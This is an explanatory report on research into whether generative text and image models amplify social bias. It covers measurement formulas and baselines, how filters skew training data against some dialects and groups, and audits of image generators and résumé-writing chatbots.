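# Do AI systems amplify social bias against marginalised groups? The evidence from generative models

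## What does it mean for an AI system to amplify a bias?

Generative models are AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, that learn from large collections of text, images or video and produce new material of the same kind. The collections come from societies in which some groups have long had less money, power and standing than others, and the models pick up patterns that reflect this. Bias amplification is a further effect, in which the output is more skewed than the baseline a researcher compares it with. Some researchers compare a model's output with its training data, and others with employment statistics, people's opinions or an even split between groups, so the same output can look exaggerated in one comparison and softened in another.

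### How the models learn

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, split into words and fragments of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next one slightly more probable. After many repetitions, those numbers reflect which words tend to appear together. If the text mostly refers to engineers as "he", the model will give "he" a high probability after a phrase about an engineer.

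The model answers a prompt one fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment at random in proportion to its probability and adding it to the text before choosing the next. The same prompt can therefore give different answers, so researchers run it many times and count how often each kind of answer appears. Most chatbots also go through preference tuning, which is further training on judgements of which answers people prefer. Newer "reasoning" systems use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before the final answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

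An image generator learns from pictures with captions. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: an encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a central network that makes the picture, and a compression stage that lets the network work on a smaller version of the picture. The leading design is the diffusion model. Developers add random noise to training pictures and train the network to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, while a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the result (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026, *How I Met Your Bias*).

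Most studies of bias rely on underspecified prompts. "A photo of an engineer" doesn't specify the engineer's gender, skin colour or age, but a picture of a face can hardly avoid showing them, so the model has to fill them in. Researchers can then generate several hundred pictures and calculate what percentage show each gender, skin colour and age group.

### Social bias and the harms it does

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. For purposes of measurement, social bias is a systematic difference in how a system portrays or treats social groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) adds that the difference must arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries".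 A marginalised group is one that such an asymmetry leaves with less power or social standing in a given society. Disabled, transgender and racial minority people in the United States are examples. The definition refers to a given society because a group that is marginalised in one country can be dominant in another.

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example through stereotype, insult or omission. Allocative harm comes from being denied something, such as a job, a loan or medical treatment. The two can be linked, since a stereotype in a model might influence which CVs it favours, but the link needs its own evidence. A finding that an image generator draws few women engineers, for example, is evidence about portrayal but does not show that any woman was denied a job. Blodgett's team found that 30 of the 146 papers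 gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, and that only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

### Where the idea came from

The term goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied models that label photographs rather than generate content. The models named the activity in a picture and the gender of the person doing it. In the training photographs that showed cooking, the cook was a woman about 67% of the time. When the trained model labelled new photographs, it identified the cook as a woman 84% of the time. The researchers assumed that the new photographs had the same composition as the training set, so they attributed the extra 17 percentage points to the model.

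Cooking showed unusually strong amplification. Across 212 activities, the gender skew increased by an average of 5 percentage points, and slightly under half of the activities showed any amplification. In a second collection, which covered 66 kinds of object, the average increase was 3.6 points. The effect was larger for activities whose data was already skewed more than 70% towards one gender, with an average increase of 7.2 points.

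The averages were sensitive to the cut-off at which the model labelled someone a man. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the predictions for the object collection and found that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When they changed only the cut-off, so that the two shares matched, the average amplification on the test photographs fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Almost all of it had come from a general tendency to guess "man".

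Later work on image generators needed a score for pictures that a model makes, as opposed to pictures that it labels. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, who compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training data, used this one:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women among the generated images for an occupation, and T is the percentage among the training images. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. Each half of the formula is a distance from an even split, and A is how much that distance grew from the training images to the generated ones. A positive score means the model amplified the skew, and a negative score means it reduced the skew.

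### One output, several verdicts

Suppose a generator's images of an occupation show 10% women, and its training images show 30%. Then A = 40 − 20 = +20 points. Replacing T with another baseline changes the score, even though the generated images stay the same. If women make up 20% of the real workforce, the score is 40 − 30 = +10. If they make up only 5%, it is 40 − 45 = −5, and the generator appears to have reduced the inequality.

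The table sets out the four baselines in common use, with invented figures for each.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Score when the output has 10% women | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | +20 | Did the model exaggerate what it learned from? |
| Population figures | 20% | +10 | Is the output more skewed than the world is? |
| Human judgements | 25% | +15 | Is the output more skewed than what people believe? |
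| Equal shares | 50% | +40 | How far is the output from showing the groups equally often? |

Wang and Russakovsky did this exercise with a real model, FitBERT, which fills in missing words. They used it to pair pronouns with occupations and scored the same outputs against several baselines with a related measure. The score was +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 against word counts from English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US labour figures for 2016. The model still leaned towards "he" overall, which increased the skew in some occupations and reduced it in others. These effects roughly cancelled out in the average, so the negative score does not show that the model was unbiased.

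Training data is the baseline that fits the original idea of amplification. Against this baseline, a model that perfectly copies an unjust record scores zero, but it can still do harm. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Its amplification score was close to zero at nearly every risk threshold. Yet at all realistic thresholds, the two racial groups in the analysis differed widely in how often the tool wrongly marked people as high risk.

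Population figures raise a different problem, because comparing a model's output with them doesn't show whether the model amplified its training data. Suppose again that the output shows 10% women and the workforce has 20%. If the training images also showed 10%, the model copied them exactly. If they showed 30%, it exaggerated the imbalance, and if they showed 5%, it reduced it. The result against the workforce is +10 in all three cases. Roos and colleagues make this point about a well-known study of Stable Diffusion by Bianchi and colleagues, which compared the output with real-world statistics and so could not show whether the model had amplified its data or merely replicated it. The difference matters in practice because the developer should fix the data if the model replicated it, but the training or the way the model generates images if the model amplified it. Papers still mix the two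 senses of amplification. Smith and colleagues define it as a shift away from the training data, but list Bianchi's study among their examples.

Researchers often cannot compare a model with its training data, because companies seldom release that data. One exception is the language model OLMo, whose training text, Dolma, is fully public. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) checked 220 occupations and found only 28 that Dolma linked more often with women than with men. Women were rarer in the text than in US employment figures, and rarer still in what the basic version of OLMo wrote. The model therefore added to a skew that was already in its training data.

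Human judgements matter most for deciding whether an association is a stereotype at all. Zhao's examples of amplified bias included the keyboard, which the model had linked more strongly with men than the data did. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people stereotypically associate with men or with women. More than half of those asked identified a stereotype for 13 of the objects, such as handbags and trucks, but nobody did for the keyboard. The model's skew was real, but it is hard to call it an exaggerated stereotype if the public does not hold the stereotype.

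Unlike the other three baselines, equal shares are openly a goal. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) gives separate names to the aims of making groups equally common and matching the proportions of some target. A system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose an even split, the make-up of a region or their own proportions. Even its "demographically neutral" setting needs a target, which is an even split unless the user changes it.

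### What the formula misses

The absolute values in the formula ignore which group is in the majority. Suppose the training images for an occupation show 70% women and the generated ones show 30%. Then A = 20 − 20 = 0, which indicates no change, although women have gone from the majority to the minority. A fall from 70% to 20% gives A = 30 − 20 = +10, which counts as amplification even though the original skew toward women has reversed. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations where the skew changed sides, which keeps these cases from distorting the average but also hides them.

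OLMo is a real example. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in both Dolma and the preference-tuned model, so the absolute-value formula shows almost no change. But Dolma mostly under-represented women, while the tuned model over-represented them in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues could see this because they also used a plain subtraction, G − T, which keeps the sign. Confusingly, they label positive values "amplification of bias", which in their formula means more women than in the data, but their main finding of amplified bias concerns women becoming rarer.

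Zhao's original score also kept the sign, so it would have been −40 for the fall from 70% to 30%. Some later studies of language models treat reversed bias as a separate category from amplified and dampened bias.

Wang and Russakovsky kept the sign too, and added direction in another sense. A model that sees a man at a keyboard can go wrong by two routes. The man may make it too ready to report a keyboard, or the keyboard may make it too ready to report a man. Their directional measure scores the routes separately:

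- From group to task: P(task predicted | group) − P(task present | group)
- From task to group: P(group predicted | task) − P(group present | task)

Here P(x | y) is the share of cases with y that also have x, and "task" means whatever the model has to recognise. If the pair occurs together more often than chance in the training data, the measure counts an increase as amplification; if less often, it counts a decrease.

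In pictures of men, the model reported keyboards less often than they appeared (0.20% against 0.32%). But in pictures of keyboards, it reported a man 78% of the time, when the true figure was 70%. The model amplified the bias when it guessed gender, so a better keyboard detector would not have helped.

The comparison with chance also corrects another flaw in Zhao's score. The object collection has about two and a half times as many men as women. Ovens counted as associated with men because men appear in 56% of the oven pictures, even though men are scarcer there than in the collection as a whole. When the model then linked ovens more strongly with women, the change counted as a reduction in bias.

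Generators can amplify bias by the same two routes. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" specifies the task and leaves the group open, while "a photo of a woman at work" specifies the group and leaves the task open. An audit that uses only occupation prompts does not test the second route. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to model-written image captions.

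Data can be balanced on the attributes that are labelled and still be skewed on those that are not. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which half the cooks are women but most of the women wear hairnets, which are not labelled. A model may learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women, but a score based only on the labelled balance will show no bias to amplify. The paper's alternative tests how well a separate program can guess the task from the gender, or the gender from the task, first with the true labels and then with the model's predictions.

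A single amplification score may be unreliable, whichever formula is used. Wang and Russakovsky found that scores often vary considerably when researchers retrain the same model from a different random start, even though accuracy barely changes. They checked 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no margin of error.

### Whether equal errors weigh equally

All these measures count a percentage point the same, whichever group loses it. A generator that takes engineers from 30% women to 10% scores +20, and so does one that takes nursery teachers from 30% men to 10%. Many researchers think the two are not equally bad. Wang and Russakovsky argue that errors with a history of systemic harm behind them can do more damage than errors without one, and that labelling too many women as cooking is worse than labelling too many men. The reasoning is that a woman has already met the same assumption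 at school and at work, so the error adds to earlier harm, while for a man it is a one-off mistake. This is plausible, but it is a claim about effects on people, so only evidence about people can support it.

There is some evidence, at least for gender, that people find errors more harmful when they reinforce a stereotype. Wang and colleagues showed people errors from an imaginary photo search, such as pictures of women that the software had wrongly tagged with an oven. In one experiment, 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. Errors that reinforced a stereotype scored 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. The gap was 1.06 points among women and 0.18 among men, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The study did not examine traits other than gender.

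A larger experiment, with 600 people, tested whether stereotyped errors in search results have effects beyond hurt feelings. After viewing a page of results, people who saw stereotyped errors showed no statistically significant difference in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour from those who saw other errors. The researchers suspect that such effects build up too slowly to detect in one session. They may be right, but this study does not support the stronger form of the argument.

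In a third experiment, with 300 people, men reported more distress at some errors that went against a stereotype, especially when the software wrongly tagged a man with something like lipstick or a skirt. Wang and colleagues suggest that anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain this reaction, and argue that, if so, designers should give it less weight.

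## How do social inequities get into training data?

Training data results from a series of human choices. People live and work under unequal conditions, some groups publish more than others, and what they publish shows some people more often or more flatteringly. Developers then copy part of the web, delete what they consider harmful or worthless, and attach labels or captions to the rest. Each step can add or reduce skew, so even before a model is trained, the data may be more unequal than the society it came from.

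### From society to the web

Training data can contain social inequities because it accurately records an unequal industry. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed about 450,000 photographs of celebrities from the film database IMDb. They calculated each person's true age from birth dates and photograph dates, and found that the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. They think the gap probably comes from hiring, status and the objectification of women in entertainment. Any dataset that includes these photographs also includes the age gap.

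People also have unequal chances to publish. Most large text collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a filtered English collection that Google made from one Common Crawl snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. For every 100 pages hosted there, India hosted 3.4 and Nigeria 0.03, although both countries have many millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures are a poor guide to where the writers live, but foreign hosting is unlikely to explain all of a gap that size.

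Men also seem to write more of the web and appear in it more often. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male, and that developers often train models on both sites. They suggest this as a possible source of bias but did not test it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) matched people named in Common Crawl to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and found that women received about 21% of the mentions. Wikidata lists more men than women, so this method overstates the imbalance.

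Another measure is how much of the text is in African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many, though not all, African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over 12 open text collections. It labelled 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2 as African American English, the highest share of the 12. The share was 0.007% in the original RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

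Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers read about 1,000 of the C4 texts the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, at every level of confidence the classifier reported. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The readers thought that 51% of the texts with these features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and some of the others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model trained on C4 therefore learns the dialect partly from imitations.

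Groups that do appear in training data may be portrayed more negatively than others. Dodge and colleagues counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. In paragraphs with the word "Jewish", 73.2% of those words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". A question-answering model trained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people when it had to choose, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's preference. The gap in the text was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera's, so a developer's choice of websites changes how the data portrays a group.

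### What filters remove from text

Developers filter web text because much of it is spam, pornography or abuse. For C4, they deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues found that this step removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English.

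Much of the deleted material was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, about 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual documents, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read some of the deleted documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

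The 42% figure may be inaccurate because it depends on the same dialect classifier that the native speakers later found unreliable. Some of the lost pages were probably lists of musicians' names, not everyday speech. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American English made up only 0.11% of C4 before filtering with the word list and 0.07% after it, so the list is not the main reason the dialect is rare.

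Newer filters often use trained classifiers to judge whether a text is English, toxic or of good quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such classifiers on equal numbers of web texts in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American English texts lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be deleted. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising, since Wikipedia's editors mostly write standard English.

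For gender, the direction depends on the kind of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to the named people they had found:

| Filter | Mentions of Western women removed | Mentions of Western men removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Toxicity classifier for Dolma, OLMo's training text | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Quality filter that favours pages resembling Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% |
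| Quality filter that favours pages resembling those Reddit users recommended | 33.1% | 44.6% |

The pattern was similar for people from formerly colonised countries. The paper concludes that filtering for harm makes women scarcer, and this is true of the word lists and toxicity classifiers. But the quality filters delete far more text. In the paper's figures, C4's word list lowers women's share of all mentions from about 21.5% to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality filter raises it to 24.7%. Some of the loss is also intended, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

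Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to transgender people and world regions. They studied 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than of cisgender ones (5.7%).

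Every sentence had already triggered at least one filter, so these percentages show which filters were triggered, not how much of the web's writing about transgender people is filtered out. Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for the study and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This suggests that the filters delete a lot of text needlessly, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

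### How filtering changes pictures

Image collections also inherit the web's imbalances. The documentation for *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, reports that European and North American settings dominate and attributes this to the web sources. Men and women appear in roughly equal numbers. Even with equal numbers, women can be depicted differently from men, and a filter that removes images with those differences can leave women underrepresented.

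OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes the best-documented case. Before training its image generator, OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual pictures. It set the filter to miss as little as possible, so the filter deleted about 5% of the collection, and most of those pictures broke no rule. In the remaining captions, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in more sexualised ways, and that the filter itself might be biased. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave similar reasons.

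To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. Since only the data differed, this is unusually direct evidence that filtering can worsen a bias in the output.

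It is less clear how a modest change in the data had such a large effect. The filter cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, which lowers the ratio of "woman" to "man" by less than a tenth. The filter may have removed an especially large share of women from business pictures, or the model may have exaggerated the change during training. OpenAI's account has no figures that would distinguish between the two explanations.

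OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight. Its example is a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. There are now two cats for every dog, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether each one came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection:

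weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within 1% of their original values. The method undid the filter's effect but left the original shortage of women CEOs in place.

Filters that select for beauty can increase women's share of the training data instead. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a program that gives aesthetic scores to pictures from LAION, a public index of web images. A strict cut-off on these scores was more likely to keep pictures whose captions mentioned women, and more likely to exclude those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ communities. A larger share is not clearly an improvement if the filter selects women for how they look.

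### Labels and captions

Captions reflect the habits of the people who write them. LAION takes its captions from the short descriptions that website owners attach to pictures, and these writers tend to mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. Similarly, toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled acceptable or harmful, and earlier research reviewed by Stranisci and colleagues found that the classifiers can copy the annotators' stereotypes. They also misclassify slurs that queer speakers have reclaimed, and some work worst on writing by the groups they should protect.

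Hiring annotators from the affected group helps, but they may disagree with each other. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study mostly agreed on whether a text contained features of African American English. Their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On whether a text reinforced a stereotype, it was −0.02. A dataset with a single "harmful" label doesn't show this disagreement, and the label depends on which annotators the developer hired.

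The choice of label categories can also exclude people from training data. Guilbeault and colleagues hired 6,392 online workers to judge the age and gender of faces, with three workers for each face. The workers could choose "non-binary" and did so in about 2% of cases. The researchers dropped those answers and collected new ones until every face had three judgements of "male" or "female". This is a reasonable way to study differences between men and women, but a model trained on the labels would have no examples of faces labelled "non-binary".

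### One bias from the census to the chatbot

The same study traced one bias through several of these steps. Age suits this purpose because researchers can check it against a true value. In US census data, the ages of working women and men do not differ systematically, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers. In 2023, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

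Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in every online collection they examined. The collections held nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from YouTube, Flickr, IMDb, Wikipedia and Google's image search. The largest had 657,035 Google pictures covering 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". On a scale of seven age bands, women looked 0.37 of a band younger than men in ordinary Google searches and 0.71 of a band younger on Wikipedia. Among celebrities whose true ages were available, the gap ranged from 3.3 years on Wikipedia to 6.5 years on IMDb. In one set of YouTube videos, 33% of women and 20% of men counted as young.

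The census does not publish ages by both gender and occupation, so the researchers matched 867 occupations to five broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but men looked older in Google's pictures. The same reversal appeared in production and services. In management, the age gap in Google's pictures was larger than in any census year. These are averages over whole industries, so they cannot show how far the pictures of any one occupation differ from reality.

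The link with status was weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Using 1,002 Americans' ratings of the occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues found that men were more likely to look older than women in high-status jobs. They call the age gap "starkest" there, but its correlation with status was only 0.08. Its correlation with earnings was 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the age gap across occupations.

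The same association appeared in text, where make-up and image editing can't make women look younger, as they might in photographs. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, which can be treated as positions in a space. Guilbeault's team used sentences such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl" to define a direction from female to male in this space, and other sentences to define one from young to old. They then measured where all 3,495 categories fell along both directions. In GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit, categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

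### The two experiments

The first experiment tested whether online pictures affect what people believe. A nationally representative sample of 459 Americans used Google's image search. One group searched for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same estimates. Each person covered 22 of 54 occupations.

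People who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, those who uploaded a woman's picture gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a man's gave estimates 0.64 years higher. Participants chose their own pictures, so some of this may reflect what they already believed. As a baseline, the control group gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as mostly female, and this gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that searched for occupations.

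Control participants, who had not searched for pictures of occupations, also preferred younger recruits for occupations they associated with women. This connects the stereotype to hiring, but it does not show that the search changed anyone's hiring preferences.

In the second experiment, in June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each combination of 32 names and 54 occupations. They matched the 16 female and 16 male names for popularity, ethnicity and the age each name suggests. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the age gap was similar, at 1.3 years.

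ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants women outscored men, so the model did not mark women down at every age. The extra benefit men got from age was small, at 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Because ChatGPT had given the men longer careers, the scores do not measure how it would treat identical résumés with different names.

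### Whether "amplify" is the right word

The paper reports that both Google's image search and ChatGPT amplify age-related gender bias. "Amplify" is accurate for the search engine, because the gap in people's estimates was wider among those who had searched for images of occupations than among those who hadn't seen the pictures. The paper compares ChatGPT's résumés with the census instead. They contain a 1.6-year gap that is absent from the workforce, which is a distortion of reality but does not show that ChatGPT exaggerated its training data.

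Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI has not released that data. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* makes the same point about AI companies in general, and quotes Guilbeault's view that the causes are probably complex. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Ana Macanovic wrote that AI models actively reproduce the biased perceptions rather than merely inherit them. "Reproduce" describes the résumé result better than "amplify", because it does not imply that the bias grew.

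The gap may even have shrunk, since it was 1.6 years in the résumés and between 3.3 and 6.5 years in the celebrity photographs. But photographs of film stars are a poor substitute for the text that ChatGPT learned from, so this comparison cannot settle the question either.

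## Whom do image generators leave out or stereotype?

Researchers test the pictures as well as the training data, because skewed data does not determine what a generator will draw. A generator may leave a group out when the prompt does not say whom to show. It may include the group but stereotype it, for example by always showing its members as poor. It may also ignore a prompt that explicitly asks for the group. Most audits of omission compare the pictures with population figures, not with the training data.

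### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested an early version of Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and compared the results with 2021 US labour figures. They labelled the pictures by race and gender using CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. From photographs of people who had identified themselves as white, Black, Asian, male or female, they calculated the average of CLIP's numbers for each group. They then gave each generated picture the race and gender labels whose averages were closest to its own numbers.

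By this method, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the workforce, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was a woman. As well as exaggerating existing majorities, the pictures reversed a real difference between cooks and chefs. White people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the US figures, but the pictures showed most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so the pictures matched the prestige of the two jobs more closely than their real racial make-up.

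Bianchi and colleagues then wrote prompts that contradicted the stereotypes they had seen. "A poor person" had produced dark-skinned faces, so they tried "a white poor person". Most of the new faces still had dark skin, but with features such as blue eyes. Prompts for an African man with a "fancy house" or a mansion produced a simple or broken-down building, although Google's image search easily found an African man in front of an ornate house. OpenAI's DALL·E also failed on "a disabled woman leading a meeting", showing the visibly disabled person listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when the researchers changed "disabled" to "blonde". These examples are hand-picked and have no failure rates, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

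In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader study, covering 146 occupations and three systems, with 210 pictures from each system for "laboratory technician" alone. They avoided assigning a race or gender to any face. Instead, they generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named genders and ethnicities, and had a program sort these into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then checked which cluster each occupational picture most resembled. The largest share, 40.1%, fell into a cluster typical of prompts for white men.

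The table gives the share of pictures in clusters associated with the word "woman". Each row covers a fifth of the occupations.

| Occupations, by women's share of US workers | Women among workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
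| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Women almost always made up a smaller share of the pictures than of the workers, even in jobs they dominate. Black people were also underrepresented. They hold 22.1% of jobs in the fifth of occupations where they are most common, but the clusters associated with "Black" contained 16.8%, 16.1% and 4.5% of the three systems' pictures for those occupations.

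This can be reconciled with the all-female nurses that Bianchi and colleagues found. An average over some 30 occupations can hide a few in which the generator exaggerates the real imbalance, and Bianchi and colleagues chose several of their ten occupations because they were known to be imbalanced. Together, the audits suggest that generators tend to exaggerate the majority in some jobs and to default to white men in general. Luccioni and colleagues did not combine occupations with named groups, so their audit does not test requests that go against a stereotype.

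### Later counts

Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Generative AI*, describe an analysis of about 8,000 occupational portraits made by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. These generators all appeared in 2022, so they are older than the paper's date suggests. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), explains the method. They entered "A portrait of" followed by each of 1,016 occupations and collected two to four pictures per prompt. They used face-recognition software to label gender and a separate program, DeepFace, to label race.

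| | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| US workers | 46.8% | 12.6% |
| Google image search | 44.5% | 5.4% |
| Midjourney | 23% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion | 35% | 5% |
| DALL·E 2 | 42% | 2% |

One weakness of the comparison is that the portraits give every occupation equal weight, however few people do it, while the labour figures cover all workers. This probably matters little for gender, since Google's pictures for the same occupations came close to the workforce's gender balance. The results for race don't fully support the paper's conclusion that all three generators amplified disparities against both baselines. Midjourney showed Black people more often than Google did, Stable Diffusion showed them about as often, and only DALL·E 2 showed them clearly less often.

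DALL·E 2 also shows that one audit's result may not hold in another. Its images had the highest share of women in this study and by far the lowest in Luccioni's, while Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones and genders in its pictures of occupations. The three teams used different occupations and labels. OpenAI could also change the service between tests or alter users' prompts without telling them, and Luccioni and colleagues had no way to check whether it had.

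Open models allow a cleaner comparison over time. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on the same 20 occupations. Each model made 20 pictures for each of five prompt wordings per occupation, or 8,000 pictures in all. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of them as men. Women's share of the pictures was lower than their share of the jobs in 2023 US labour figures by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in 2.1, 31 in XL and 20 in 3 Medium. Even in ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. For example, women are 92% of American hair stylists but were 31% of the hair stylists in XL's pictures.

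The newest of the four versions was better overall, but not for every job. Men made up 98% of the pilots it generated, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions. White faces became slightly more common across the four versions, rising from 56.7% to 62.0%.

### Generators in use in 2026

The Stable Diffusion versions above are no longer the most advanced systems. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 25 prompts, such as an engineer debugging a project, based on lecture topics from four university courses. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each model, 500 in total, and two people labelled every picture by eye. The shares below come from adding up the paper's counts for its nine kinds of prompt.

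| | Men | Women | Gender unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, one person | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT Image 2, groups | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Imagen 4, one person | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Imagen 4, groups | 64% | 20% | 16% |

About 74% of American bachelor's students in computer science are men and 24% are women. Men made up a far larger share of the engineers GPT Image 2 drew alone, and the nine women it drew alone were all in pictures about interface design. Its pictures of groups were split almost evenly between men and women.

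The paper describes both models' groups as more balanced, which overstates the change for Imagen 4. Its share of men fell in groups partly because the share of figures whose gender the labellers could not tell doubled, while the share of women rose by only four points. Skin tone was also uneven, with light-skinned people making up 84% of GPT Image 2's single portraits and 95% of Imagen 4's.

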